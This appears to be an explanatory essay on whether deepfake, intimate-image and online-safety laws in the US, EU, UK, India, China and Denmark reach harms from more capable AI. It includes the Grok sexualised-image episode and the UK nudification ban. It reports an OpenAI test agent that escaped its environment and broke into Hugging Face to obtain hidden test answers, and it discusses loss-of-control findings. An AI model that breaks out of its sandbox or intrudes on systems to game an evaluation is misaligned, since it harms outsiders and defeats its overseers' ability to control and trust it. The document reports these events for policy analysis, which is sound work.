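# Do deepfake and digital-safety laws cover the harms expected from more capable AI?

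## What these laws were written for, and what more capable AI is expected to do

A deepfake is an image, audio clip or video that software has made or altered so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word dates from late 2017, when a Reddit user with that screen name began posting pornographic videos with film actresses' faces swapped in. American states started legislating in 2019 against sexual images of people who had never posed for them and faked footage of candidates shortly before a vote. Their statutes, and the many that followed elsewhere, are synthetic-media laws, meaning laws about artificial content. Some ban it, while others require websites to take it down, require a label on it, or give people a right over their own likeness.

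Digital-safety laws grew out of alarm among parents, campaigners and politicians in the 2010s about what people, especially children, encountered on social media, from bullying to posts that encouraged self-harm. Pursuing every poster was impractical, so lawmakers required social media companies to assess and reduce harm to their users. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 is a leading example.

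Frontier AI laws bind the developers of the most capable models because of what those models could do, and they can apply before anyone is harmed. Lawmakers did not design deepfake and digital-safety laws around the abilities of AI models. Whether these laws also cover the harms that researchers expect from better AI depends more on their wording than on their purpose.

### How wording decides a law's reach

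A statute applies only if certain facts, called its scope conditions, are true. In this field, six of these conditions mostly determine whether a law applies.

The object is the thing the law is about, such as an image, an online service or an AI model. The regulated person is whoever carries the duty or can commit the offence, such as the maker of a picture or the company that hosts it. The triggering act is what that person has to do or fail to do for the law to apply, such as creating, sharing, hosting or supplying something. The mental element is what the person must know or intend. It matters mostly in criminal law, and a regulator enforcing a company's safety duties often does not need to prove it. The listed harm is the injury or type of content that the statute names. Finally, there must be a link to the country, such as the service having users there.

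A law applies only if all six conditions are met. Drafters often let any one of a long list of offences satisfy a single condition. This makes it easy to overestimate the effect of an amendment, because adding a new harm to the list widens the law only for people and services that already meet every other condition.

The Online Safety Act applies to search services and user-to-user services that have links with the UK, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). User-to-user services are those on which one user can encounter content that another user made or shared. If children are likely to use a service, its provider must keep them away from certain material, including anything that promotes or encourages eating disorders.

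Suppose a fourteen-year-old in Leeds reads a post in praise of starvation on a forum. The forum's operator has child-safety duties because members write the posts, the forum has British users, children visit it, and the content is on the list. If the same words appeared on a website whose owner writes every page and where visitors cannot post, the harm to the reader would be the same. But these duties would not apply, because users could not encounter each other's content and the site is not a search engine. Some other law might apply to the owner.

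Such a gap can be deliberate, because each condition also protects somebody from regulation. Woodhouse reports that some critics think the Act already threatens free expression, privacy and data security, while others want it strengthened, partly to deal with AI.

### The harms that researchers expect

The fullest survey of the harms is the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and divides the risks into three groups: malicious use, which is harm that somebody intends; malfunctions, which are failures of the system itself; and systemic risks, which come from wide deployment across society and the economy. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale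 harm from general-purpose models. The Report's evidence stops before December 2025, so the table below adds what has changed in 2026.

| Expected harm | Group | Standing at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, blackmail and sexual images made with AI | Malicious use | Observed, though nobody has good figures for how common it is |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | Malicious use | Observed in experiments; real cases exist, but evidence of wide use is thin |
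| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Observed, by criminals and by groups with links to states |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Malicious use | Forecast, largely from tests of what models know |
| False or faulty output | Malfunction | Observed |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Forecast; an incident in 2026 showed some of the ingredients |
| Loss of jobs or wages | Systemic | Disputed, with early signs among younger workers |
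| Weaker judgement and dependence on chatbots | Systemic | Observed in some users; cause and scale uncertain |

The observed harms vary considerably. Swindlers have used cloned voices and faces to get executives to transfer millions, and lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that a chatbot invented. Nobody disputes that such harm occurs, but the record gives little indication of how much there is. Most of the evidence on fake content comes from incident databases and journalism, and victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it.

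The forecasts vary too. Concern about biological weapons rests on results such as one that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which a model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice make such a weapon. But some experts argue that most novices would still fail to obtain the equipment and regulated materials or carry out the procedures. Few experiments have tested this directly, partly because running or publishing them could break the law.

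The rest of this comparison leaves out employment, although AI's effect on it may be the largest of all. Neither synthetic-media laws nor digital-safety laws were written to protect jobs.

Loss of control is the most contested entry. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. This would require a system to have the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. At the time of writing, they judged that existing systems lacked the capability. They reported that experts were divided, with some finding such scenarios implausible and others considering human extinction a possible outcome.

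In the summer of 2026, an AI agent under test at OpenAI got out of its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the hidden answers to the test. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, accounts or other software, with little supervision. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that experts disagreed about whether to call the agent "rogue". Alan Woodward, who teaches cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, thought it had done what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word in the sense that the agent's conduct went far beyond anything OpenAI intended. The damage disclosed at the time was modest. The agent had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

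In September, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three conditions had now occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The Panel did not predict severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Its definition of loss of control is broader than the Report's, covering any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Report and co-chairs the Panel, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

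Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined ordinary company liability. Both readings fit what happened, since an agent took a step nobody wanted and a company had left it room to do so. But they suggest different legal responses. If oversight failed, lawmakers have an obvious company to regulate and a familiar way to do it. If training methods produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions, as the Panel fears, penalties after the event may not be enough. The incident is good evidence that an agent can commit an intrusion without being ordered to, but it is weak evidence about anything irreversible because people managed to stop it.

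Synthetic-media and digital-safety laws followed years of complaints from identifiable victims, but harms that are only forecast have no victims yet. As summarised in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN panel had already said in a preliminary report in July that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has gone. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and add that acting early can entrench measures that do not work.

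### What AI systems can do at the end of 2026

AI capabilities have moved well past the evidence in the Report. One common measure is how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Bengio and colleagues put it at 2.5 hours in 2025. In November 2026 METR, the evaluation group behind the measure, reported up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The Report also stated that no one had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish; the nearest case was an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people made the critical decisions. That statement was out of date within months, after the Hugging Face breach, in which an agent combined several vulnerabilities and broke into a live system.

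Encryption is another example. Bengio and colleagues said that breaking it was beyond current systems, which lacked the necessary precise numerical reasoning. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #87* that in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that they had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic. These weaknesses do not yet amount to a broken cipher, and the companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public. Still, the Report's assessment had lasted about ten months from publication. By comparison, the Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and is expected to be fully implemented in mid-2027, according to Woodhouse.

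The type of harm is changing along with the scale. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from harmful output to harmful action, because a model that can use tools can open files, retrieve credentials, run code and move money, possibly before any human reviewer steps in. A statute about content can easily cover a picture or a post, but it is much less clear which law would cover a sequence of commands.

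### Five test cases

The five situations below test the scope conditions one at a time. The first is the kind of event the drafters had in mind, and the last involves no image, no user and, so far, no victim.

A man makes a sexual deepfake of a former colleague by running an ordinary photograph of her through software that turns it into a fake nude, then posts the result on a social network. She is real and identifiable, and she never agreed. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

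*The private conversation.* A user in a mental-health crisis talks every night to a companion chatbot, one meant for continuing emotional or social company. The chatbot's replies agree with the user's darkest beliefs, and the crisis gets worse. Nobody else sees the exchange, and nobody at the company intended the harm. Platform data in the Report suggest that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 490,000 people at the time, showed signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Many may have been unwell before they used the chatbot, and Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular condition. The test case assumes that the conversation did make this user's crisis worse.

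*The truthful persuader.* A voter discusses an election with a chatbot and changes her vote as a result. Everything the chatbot said was true, it impersonated no one and showed her no fabricated pictures, and she knew throughout that it was a machine. The size of the effect is again an assumption. In the largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues list, with 76,977 participants, AI shifted views on policy issues by 12 percentage points, but studies of this type generally measure what people say they agree with rather than how they vote.

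*The agent acts on its own initiative.* A user gives an AI agent a lawful task, and the agent harms an outsider to finish it, for example by breaking into that person's computer systems. The user did not ask for the harm, the developer did not intend it, and neither knew about it until afterwards. The Hugging Face breach is the nearest real event, although the developer and the user were the same company in that case.

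In one hypothetical case, a developer is testing an unreleased model, and it finds serious weaknesses in security systems that banks, hospitals and governments rely on. The developer has published nothing, and no one has yet exploited the weaknesses. The announcement by Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 brought this case close to reality.

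## How deepfake laws define what they prohibit

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to post a fake nude of a former colleague, as the man in the first test case does, if a prosecutor can prove several facts about the picture and what he did with it. The Act also requires many websites and apps to remove such pictures on request. Synthetic-media laws elsewhere share many of its elements, so this section examines it first.

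### The American definition, element by element

Congress made it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery". It defined the term as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual, created or altered by technological means, that a reasonable person could not tell apart from a genuine one.

Congress took its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 provision of the U.S. Code that lets people sue over leaked pictures of themselves. A picture qualifies if it shows certain uncovered body parts (genitals, pubic area, anus or an adult woman's nipple), sexual fluids, or sexually explicit conduct. A fake of the colleague in a bikini would normally not qualify, however much it humiliated her. Nor would a fake sexual recording in her cloned voice, because the depiction has to be visual.

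Under the 2025 law, a person is identifiable only if they appear at least partly in the image, together with their face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic such as a birthmark. The 2022 law also accepts identification from information displayed alongside the image, but Congress left those words out in 2025. If a man posts a headless fake nude of a woman with her name and employer typed underneath, a prosecutor may have to argue that the caption is a "distinguishing characteristic".

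The technology element excludes almost nothing. It covers software, machine learning, AI and "any other computer-generated or technological means", so it applies to images made by hand in an old photo editor as well as those made with the newest image model.

The realism test, which matters more, requires that a reasonable person viewing the image as a whole find it indistinguishable from an authentic picture of that individual. The federal law on child abuse images, available on govinfo, requires only that an image be "virtually indistinguishable", and it expressly excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. Congress included neither the word "virtually" nor the list of exceptions in the 2025 Act, although a cartoon would presumably fail the test anyway. Competent fakes now pass such a test easily. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants correctly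 identified AI-generated images only 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The defendant must knowingly publish the picture through an online service. If the victim is an adult, the prosecutor must also show that she did not consent to publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture shows in a public or commercial setting, that it is not a matter of public concern, and that the publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it. Because actual harm is enough, a man who thought he was sharing a joke can be guilty if his colleague suffers psychological, financial or reputational damage. If the victim is under 18, the prosecutor need not show harm but must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the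 victim is a minor.

The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse as well as to publishing digital forgeries. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims by calls, voicemails, texts and web postings, according to the US Department of Justice. A court sentenced him to 15 years, 404 Media reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Given the Act's maximum sentences, the other crimes presumably account for most of that term, so the case is weak evidence of how judges will sentence someone who has only posted a fake.

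### The 48-hour removal duty

Because a conviction comes months or years after the picture has spread, the Act also places duties on the services that carry it. A "covered platform" must let people report intimate images published without their consent. It must remove a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a short statement of good-faith belief that it was published without consent, and contact details.

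A service open to the public is a covered platform if it primarily provides a forum for user-generated content, or if it publishes or hosts nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. Congress exempted broadband providers, email, and sites that consist mainly of material chosen by the operator, if any chat or comment function is incidental. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the test seems to apply to each service separately, so a company can have one covered product even if its main business is not covered.

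The Take It Down Act's removal duty covers more than its criminal offense does. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, raised this objection soon after the law passed, and the Act's text supports it. Someone requesting removal need not show harm, and newsworthy pictures are not exempt. A platform that deletes a lawful image in good faith is immune from claims over the deletion. The Act has no penalty for false requests and no procedure for the person who posted the image to object. A cautious company will therefore delete when in doubt. This harms lawful speech, but it is also why the duty might work for victims, who cannot wait while lawyers argue over whether a picture is of public concern.

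If a platform ignores a request, the victim can complain to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, but the Act gives her no express right to sue. She might sue the person who posted the image under the 2022 law, which allows damages of up to $150,000 without proof of actual losses. The National Association of Attorneys General considers it unsettled whether that law covers fakes. In 2025 Congress created separate offences for real images and forgeries but did not add forgeries to the 2022 law, which suggests that the 2022 law covers only real images. But the 2025 Act defines a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", the same term the 2022 law uses.

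The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026, after giving platforms a year to prepare, and opened a website for complaints. Its chairman had already sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit. A day after enforcement began, the FTC sent warnings to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools like the one the man used. In its template for those letters, the FTC says staff had reason to believe each site was a covered platform without a proper removal process, but it makes no formal finding. The warnings concerned the removal process because the Act does not forbid supplying the tools, although other laws have begun to do so.

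Each violation can cost a platform $53,088. In its guidance for businesses, the FTC also recommends measures that the Act does not require, such as giving every request a tracking number and using hashes (digital fingerprints of files) to stop a deleted image from reappearing. In September the FTC was still asking the public for evidence in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). None of these notices reports a fine.

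Prosecutors have moved faster, and in June 2026 they seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. It was the first seizure under the Act. Italian police had alerted US authorities to the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice.

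### State laws

Most states had passed deepfake laws before the federal Act. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, counted 47 states with some kind of deepfake law in mid-2025, and sexual images were the most common subject. Fewer states have laws on election deepfakes. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 28 at the end of 2025. Since 2024, federal courts have blocked some of these election laws on free-speech grounds.

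Election statutes use different elements. Texas's 2019 law, one of the earliest, applies only to video, with or without nudity, only within 30 days of an election, and only if the maker intends to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result.

There is no comparable running total of deepfake fraud laws, partly because states can use ordinary theft and impersonation laws to prosecute someone who commits fraud with a cloned voice. A few states have still created specific offences for it. New Hampshire's covers a deepfake of an identifiable person made to extort or to cause financial or reputational harm, and Pennsylvania's 2025 law on digital forgery raises the penalty when the aim is to defraud. New Jersey passed a broader law the same year that punishes people who make or share deceptive media to further another crime.

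### Definitions in Europe and Asia

The European Union's AI Act defines a "deep fake" in Article 3(60) as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. This covers both a fake recording of a minister and a fake photograph of smoke over a real airport. The definition is much wider than the American one because its legal consequences are much lighter. Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to make a deep fake to disclose that the content is artificial. For evidently artistic or satirical work, a discreet notice is enough. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

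This duty binds "deployers", a term that excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it probably doesn't cover the man with the fake nude. A separate 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states, by June 2027, to make sharing such images a crime.

Article 50 also requires companies that provide generative systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that machines can detect them. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment the EU adopted that summer gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, but did not change the date for disclosing deep fakes.

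India's rules for online intermediaries, which took effect on 20 February 2026, define "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it appears real, and that portrays a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for real. The definition excludes routine editing done in good faith. Services that let people make such material must label it and embed a traceable identifier. Large social media companies must ask users to declare it and then check the declaration. The rules also cut the time for removing unlawful content to three hours after a court or government order, and to two hours after a complaint about sexual or impersonating images.

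China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, apply to any text, image, audio, video or virtual scene that AI generates, whether or not it depicts a real person or deceives anyone. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and, for many kinds of content, add a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when they find one or suspect that the content is AI-generated. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

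Denmark's government published a bill in 2025 that would amend copyright law to give people control over realistic digital imitations of their own appearance and voice. The right would last until 50 years after death. Others would need consent to make an imitation available to the public, with exceptions for satire and parody. The person imitated would not need to prove that the imitation was sexual, that anyone believed it or that it harmed them.

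| Rule | Medium covered | Real person needed? | Deception needed? | Act punished | Person bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime | Intimate images and video | Yes, identifiable | Must look authentic | Knowingly publishing, or threatening to | Anyone |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | Intimate images and video, real or fake | Yes, identifiable | No | Failing to remove within 48 hours | Covered platforms |
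| EU AI Act, deep fake disclosure | Image, audio, video | No; a real place or event is enough | Must falsely appear authentic | Failing to disclose | Professional users of AI |
| India's 2026 rules | Audio, image, video | No | Must appear real | Failing to label, check or remove | Online intermediaries |
| China's labelling measures | Text, image, audio, video, virtual scenes | No | No | Failing to label; tampering with labels | Providers, platforms, users |
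| Denmark's 2025 bill | Appearance and voice, in any digital form | Yes | Must be realistic | Making available without consent | Anyone who shares it |

### Where the definitions give out

Suppose a man has a chatbot write a pornographic story about a colleague, using her real name, and posts it. The American offence would not apply because it covers only visual material. The Indian rules and the EU's definition of a deep fake also exclude text, and the Danish bill would protect only her appearance and voice, which a story does not copy. The EU separately requires disclosure of AI-written text, but only if it is published to inform people on matters of public interest, and a publisher is exempt if someone reviews the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. China's measures cover the story, but the remedy is a notice that AI wrote it, which would do little to help her.

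Now he telephones her mother, speaking live in the colleague's cloned voice, and asks for money. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that can clone a voice from three seconds of recorded speech. People are also poor at detecting synthetic speech. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the artificial passages in 20 recordings, and the listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic speech. Their ratings of how the voices sounded did differ between real and synthetic speech, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising what it meant. The sample was small, and the listeners, unlike the mother, had been told to listen for fakes.

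The scam call falls outside the American definition because it is neither intimate nor visual, and outside the Danish one because a private call makes nothing available to the public. The EU, India and China all include audio, but they rely on disclosure, which a swindler has every reason to leave out. Rules that make the software add a label work better, unless he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, where no provider can see what he does. Fraud law already covers him everywhere. McDermott (2026) reports in *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* that the American agency is also considering new requirements for platforms whose advertising systems spread impersonation scams. Those requirements would help with a fake advertisement but not with a phone call.

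Some of these laws do not cover invented people. A dating profile might use the generated face of a woman who has never existed. The American Act does not apply because no identifiable individual appears, and nobody holds the Danish right. The EU's definition arguably excludes a wholly invented face because it requires resemblance to something that exists, although the provider of the image generator must still mark the file. India's wording probably covers the profile, because it is enough that people would take the woman for a natural person, and China's clearly does.

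The legal effect of labelling a deepfake varies between systems. If the man stamps "AI-generated" across the fake nude, he complies with the EU, Indian and Chinese labelling rules, though the picture may well be illegal for other reasons. Under the Danish bill the stamp would make no difference, because the wrong is the lack of consent. American law is less clear, because he could argue that a reasonable person who views the stamped image "as a whole" can tell it from an authentic one, so the realism element is not met. The June seizures suggest that this argument is weak. The domain names, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, indicated that the content was fake, and a federal judge still found probable cause to believe that the domains were being used to violate the Act. But probable cause is a low standard, and a warning in a web address is not the same as one on the picture itself.

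In the final case, he makes the image and keeps it on his phone. The American offence does not apply because he has not "published" the image, and the Danish right does not apply because he has not made it "available to the public". Platforms have nothing to remove. Only the rules for providers apply at this stage, and they require the software to put a label in the file when it creates the image. American law does cover threats, however. If he threatens to post the picture in order to extort something from her or to distress her, he can go to prison for up to 18 months even if he never posts it.

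### What better models change

American deepfake law works well for the case that prompted it, a realistic sexual image of a real woman on a public website. The law sets a deadline for removing the image and lets prosecutors bring charges, whatever software made it. Better image models at first widen the law's reach, because a clumsy composite from 2018 might have failed the realism test that today's output passes. Once nobody can tell generated images from real ones, further progress in image generation doesn't affect whether the definition applies.

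Platforms must remove only the reported image and known identical copies. Congress wrote this duty for the usual problem at the time, which was one picture spreading. The remedy may not work against a harasser who can generate a new picture every few seconds, because he never has to post the same one twice and his victim would have to find and report each variant.

Most of what more capable AI can do produces no depiction. A chatbot can deepen a user's crisis without showing him a false picture of anyone. An AI system can persuade a voter without deceiving her, and if she already knows she is dealing with AI, Article 50's requirement that people know this is also met. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer does so through commands, and a developer whose unreleased model finds flaws in banks' security has published nothing.

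The broad labelling laws come closest to covering these cases because they apply even when content has no victim and deceives no one. Chinese providers must label a chatbot's text just as they must label a face-swap. But a label only identifies where content came from, and it doesn't make working attack code less dangerous. Legislators could cover the pornographic story and the mother's phone call by adding text and audio to the narrower definitions, but those definitions would still exclude the intrusion.

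## From banning images to banning the tools that make them

A law against publishing fake nudes doesn't stop anyone from selling the software that makes them. In 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union made it unlawful to supply such software. The issue had become urgent that January because of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X.

### What Grok did

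In late December 2025, users of X began sending Grok's public account photographs of real women and children and asking it to remove the subjects' clothes or put them in bikinis and sexual poses. The account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted over 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine.

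Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images to estimate how many were sexual. One detected women and the other classified pictures as sexual or not, and the reporters checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The same proportion of 4.6 million images over 11 days is about three million, including pictures of men and children.

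The Center's most quoted figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is less certain because it is based on only 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age would add to the uncertainty. The Center also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, and neither estimate shows how many people had agreed to the picture. Still, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found much the same pattern in a third count, with 53% of more than 20,000 images containing people in minimal attire, most of them women. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

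On 8 January, X limited image generation to paying users. About a week later, it said Grok's X account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

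Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, could not investigate the standalone Grok app because the Online Safety Act does not regulate that type of service. Parliament had passed a law in 2025 that could apply to Grok's users, making it a crime to create a fake intimate image of someone without consent or to ask for one, but the offence was not yet in force. The Grok controversy prompted ministers to bring it into force, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026).

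That offence covers making a fake nude and keeping it on a phone, which the publication laws do not cover. But police still have to pursue users one at a time, and Grok had an enormous number of users and only one supplier.

### Three bans on generators

The British ban on nudification tools was under way before the worst of the Grok episode. Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that ministers had announced the ban in a strategy on violence against women and girls, then tabled it in February partly in response to an amendment by Baroness Bertin, a Conservative peer. The European ban owes more to Grok. It followed global outrage over the chatbot's pictures, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

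| Rule | Acts covered | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence, intimate images of adults | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator | 3 years in prison, a fine, or both | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence, child abuse images | The same acts, and possession | 5 years in prison, a fine, or both | Passed; not yet in force on 28 July 2026 |
| EU ban, both kinds of image | Placing a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it for this purpose | €35 million, or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

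The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England to make or supply a nudification tool if a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that it was made or supplied for creating fake intimate images. Prosecutors need not prove what the maker intended or that anyone used the tool. A website that advertises undressing cannot avoid liability with small print saying it is for entertainment. Makers have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use on people who had not consented. Directors who agree to the offence or knowingly let it happen are guilty along with their company. Firms that store what users upload are exempt if they did not know what it was and removed it promptly once they did.

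The offence on child abuse images is stricter in most respects. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* gives no defence of reasonable steps, and it punishes people for having the generator unless they received it unasked and got rid of it within a reasonable time, or had no reason to suspect what it was. But prosecutors must show that someone "made or adapted" the generator to produce such images. The main target is an image model retrained on abuse material, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). The offence is much harder to apply to an ordinary image model that a determined user could get to produce such images. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on children's online safety, tried to add a risk assessment for this kind of image generation. She lost by 145 votes to 121, according to the official voting record, UK Parliament's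 *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

A ban on possession also applies to people who want to test such models to stop them. The Act therefore lets ministers authorise organisations to hold the models for that purpose, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

The European ban applies to providers in two cases, and the second goes further than anything in the British Act. The first is when generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. The second is when the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban therefore also covers companies that never intended to offer nudification tools.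 The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

Grok in early January would probably have failed this test, since any user could get a sexual picture with one sentence. But the ban covers only realistic images of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Its preamble expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals neither, so a large share of the bikini pictures that caused the outrage would not be covered. In Britain the question would be whether a reasonable person would say that xAI supplied a general chatbot "for use as" a generator of intimate images. That was doubtful in December 2025, but it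 became easier to argue each day the Grok account kept posting sexualised pictures of real women in large numbers.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that, on the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also used its separate powers over large platforms to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. A planned EU directive would add criminal offences for AI systems designed or adapted to produce child abuse images. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a provisional deal on the directive in June, but that it still needs formal adoption.

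### The attempt to criminalise unsafe chatbots

Kidron wanted to extend the same approach to text. On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords approved a set of her amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. One of them, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), would have made it an offence to create or supply a chatbot that produces language promoting terrorism, or content that threatens national security or encourages activity that threatens public safety. It would also have been an offence to supply a chatbot without assessing those risks, or to release one without acting on the risks found. The maximum sentence would have been five years. For users under 18, the amendment would have banned a wider range of content, including encouragement of suicide, self-injury and eating disorders, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

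Kidron mainly argued that families had no one to turn to for help. The police do not treat a chatbot as a person, so they have no perpetrator to pursue, and the regulator has no duty to take up individual complaints. She told the Lords about a boy who died by suicide after long exchanges with a chatbot, and about tests in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan a shooting.

Ministers said they shared her aim but preferred regulation, and asked for time to consult. On the same day, the Lords also voted by 83 to 64 to give the government a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. In the final debate in April, Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said the dispute was about "the most effective and enforceable way in practice" to achieve that aim. He offered a progress report by the end of the year, which Kidron dismissed as "process not action", according to Parallel Parliament.

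The chatbot offences did not become law, though the power to regulate later survived. The UK Parliament record shows that the Lords voted by 121 to 115 on 16 April not to insist on the offences, and the government's list of measures in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* includes the nudification ban but no chatbot offence. Two law firms have reported the outcome incorrectly. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act makes it a criminal offence to make available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, and RPC was still describing the amendments as pending in June, six weeks after the Bill had become law.

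The defeated clause had a serious drafting problem. Its first offence contained no mental element and no defence for a company that had taken precautions, so a single user tricking the chatbot once might have made the supplier criminally liable. If eight chatbots in ten fail such tests, most of the industry would have been open to prosecution as soon as the clause took effect. Kidron might reply that this was intended, and she had offered to refine the wording with the government. The duties to assess risks and act on them were easier to defend, because a company could know in advance whether it had complied.

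### Could the same approach cover other capabilities?

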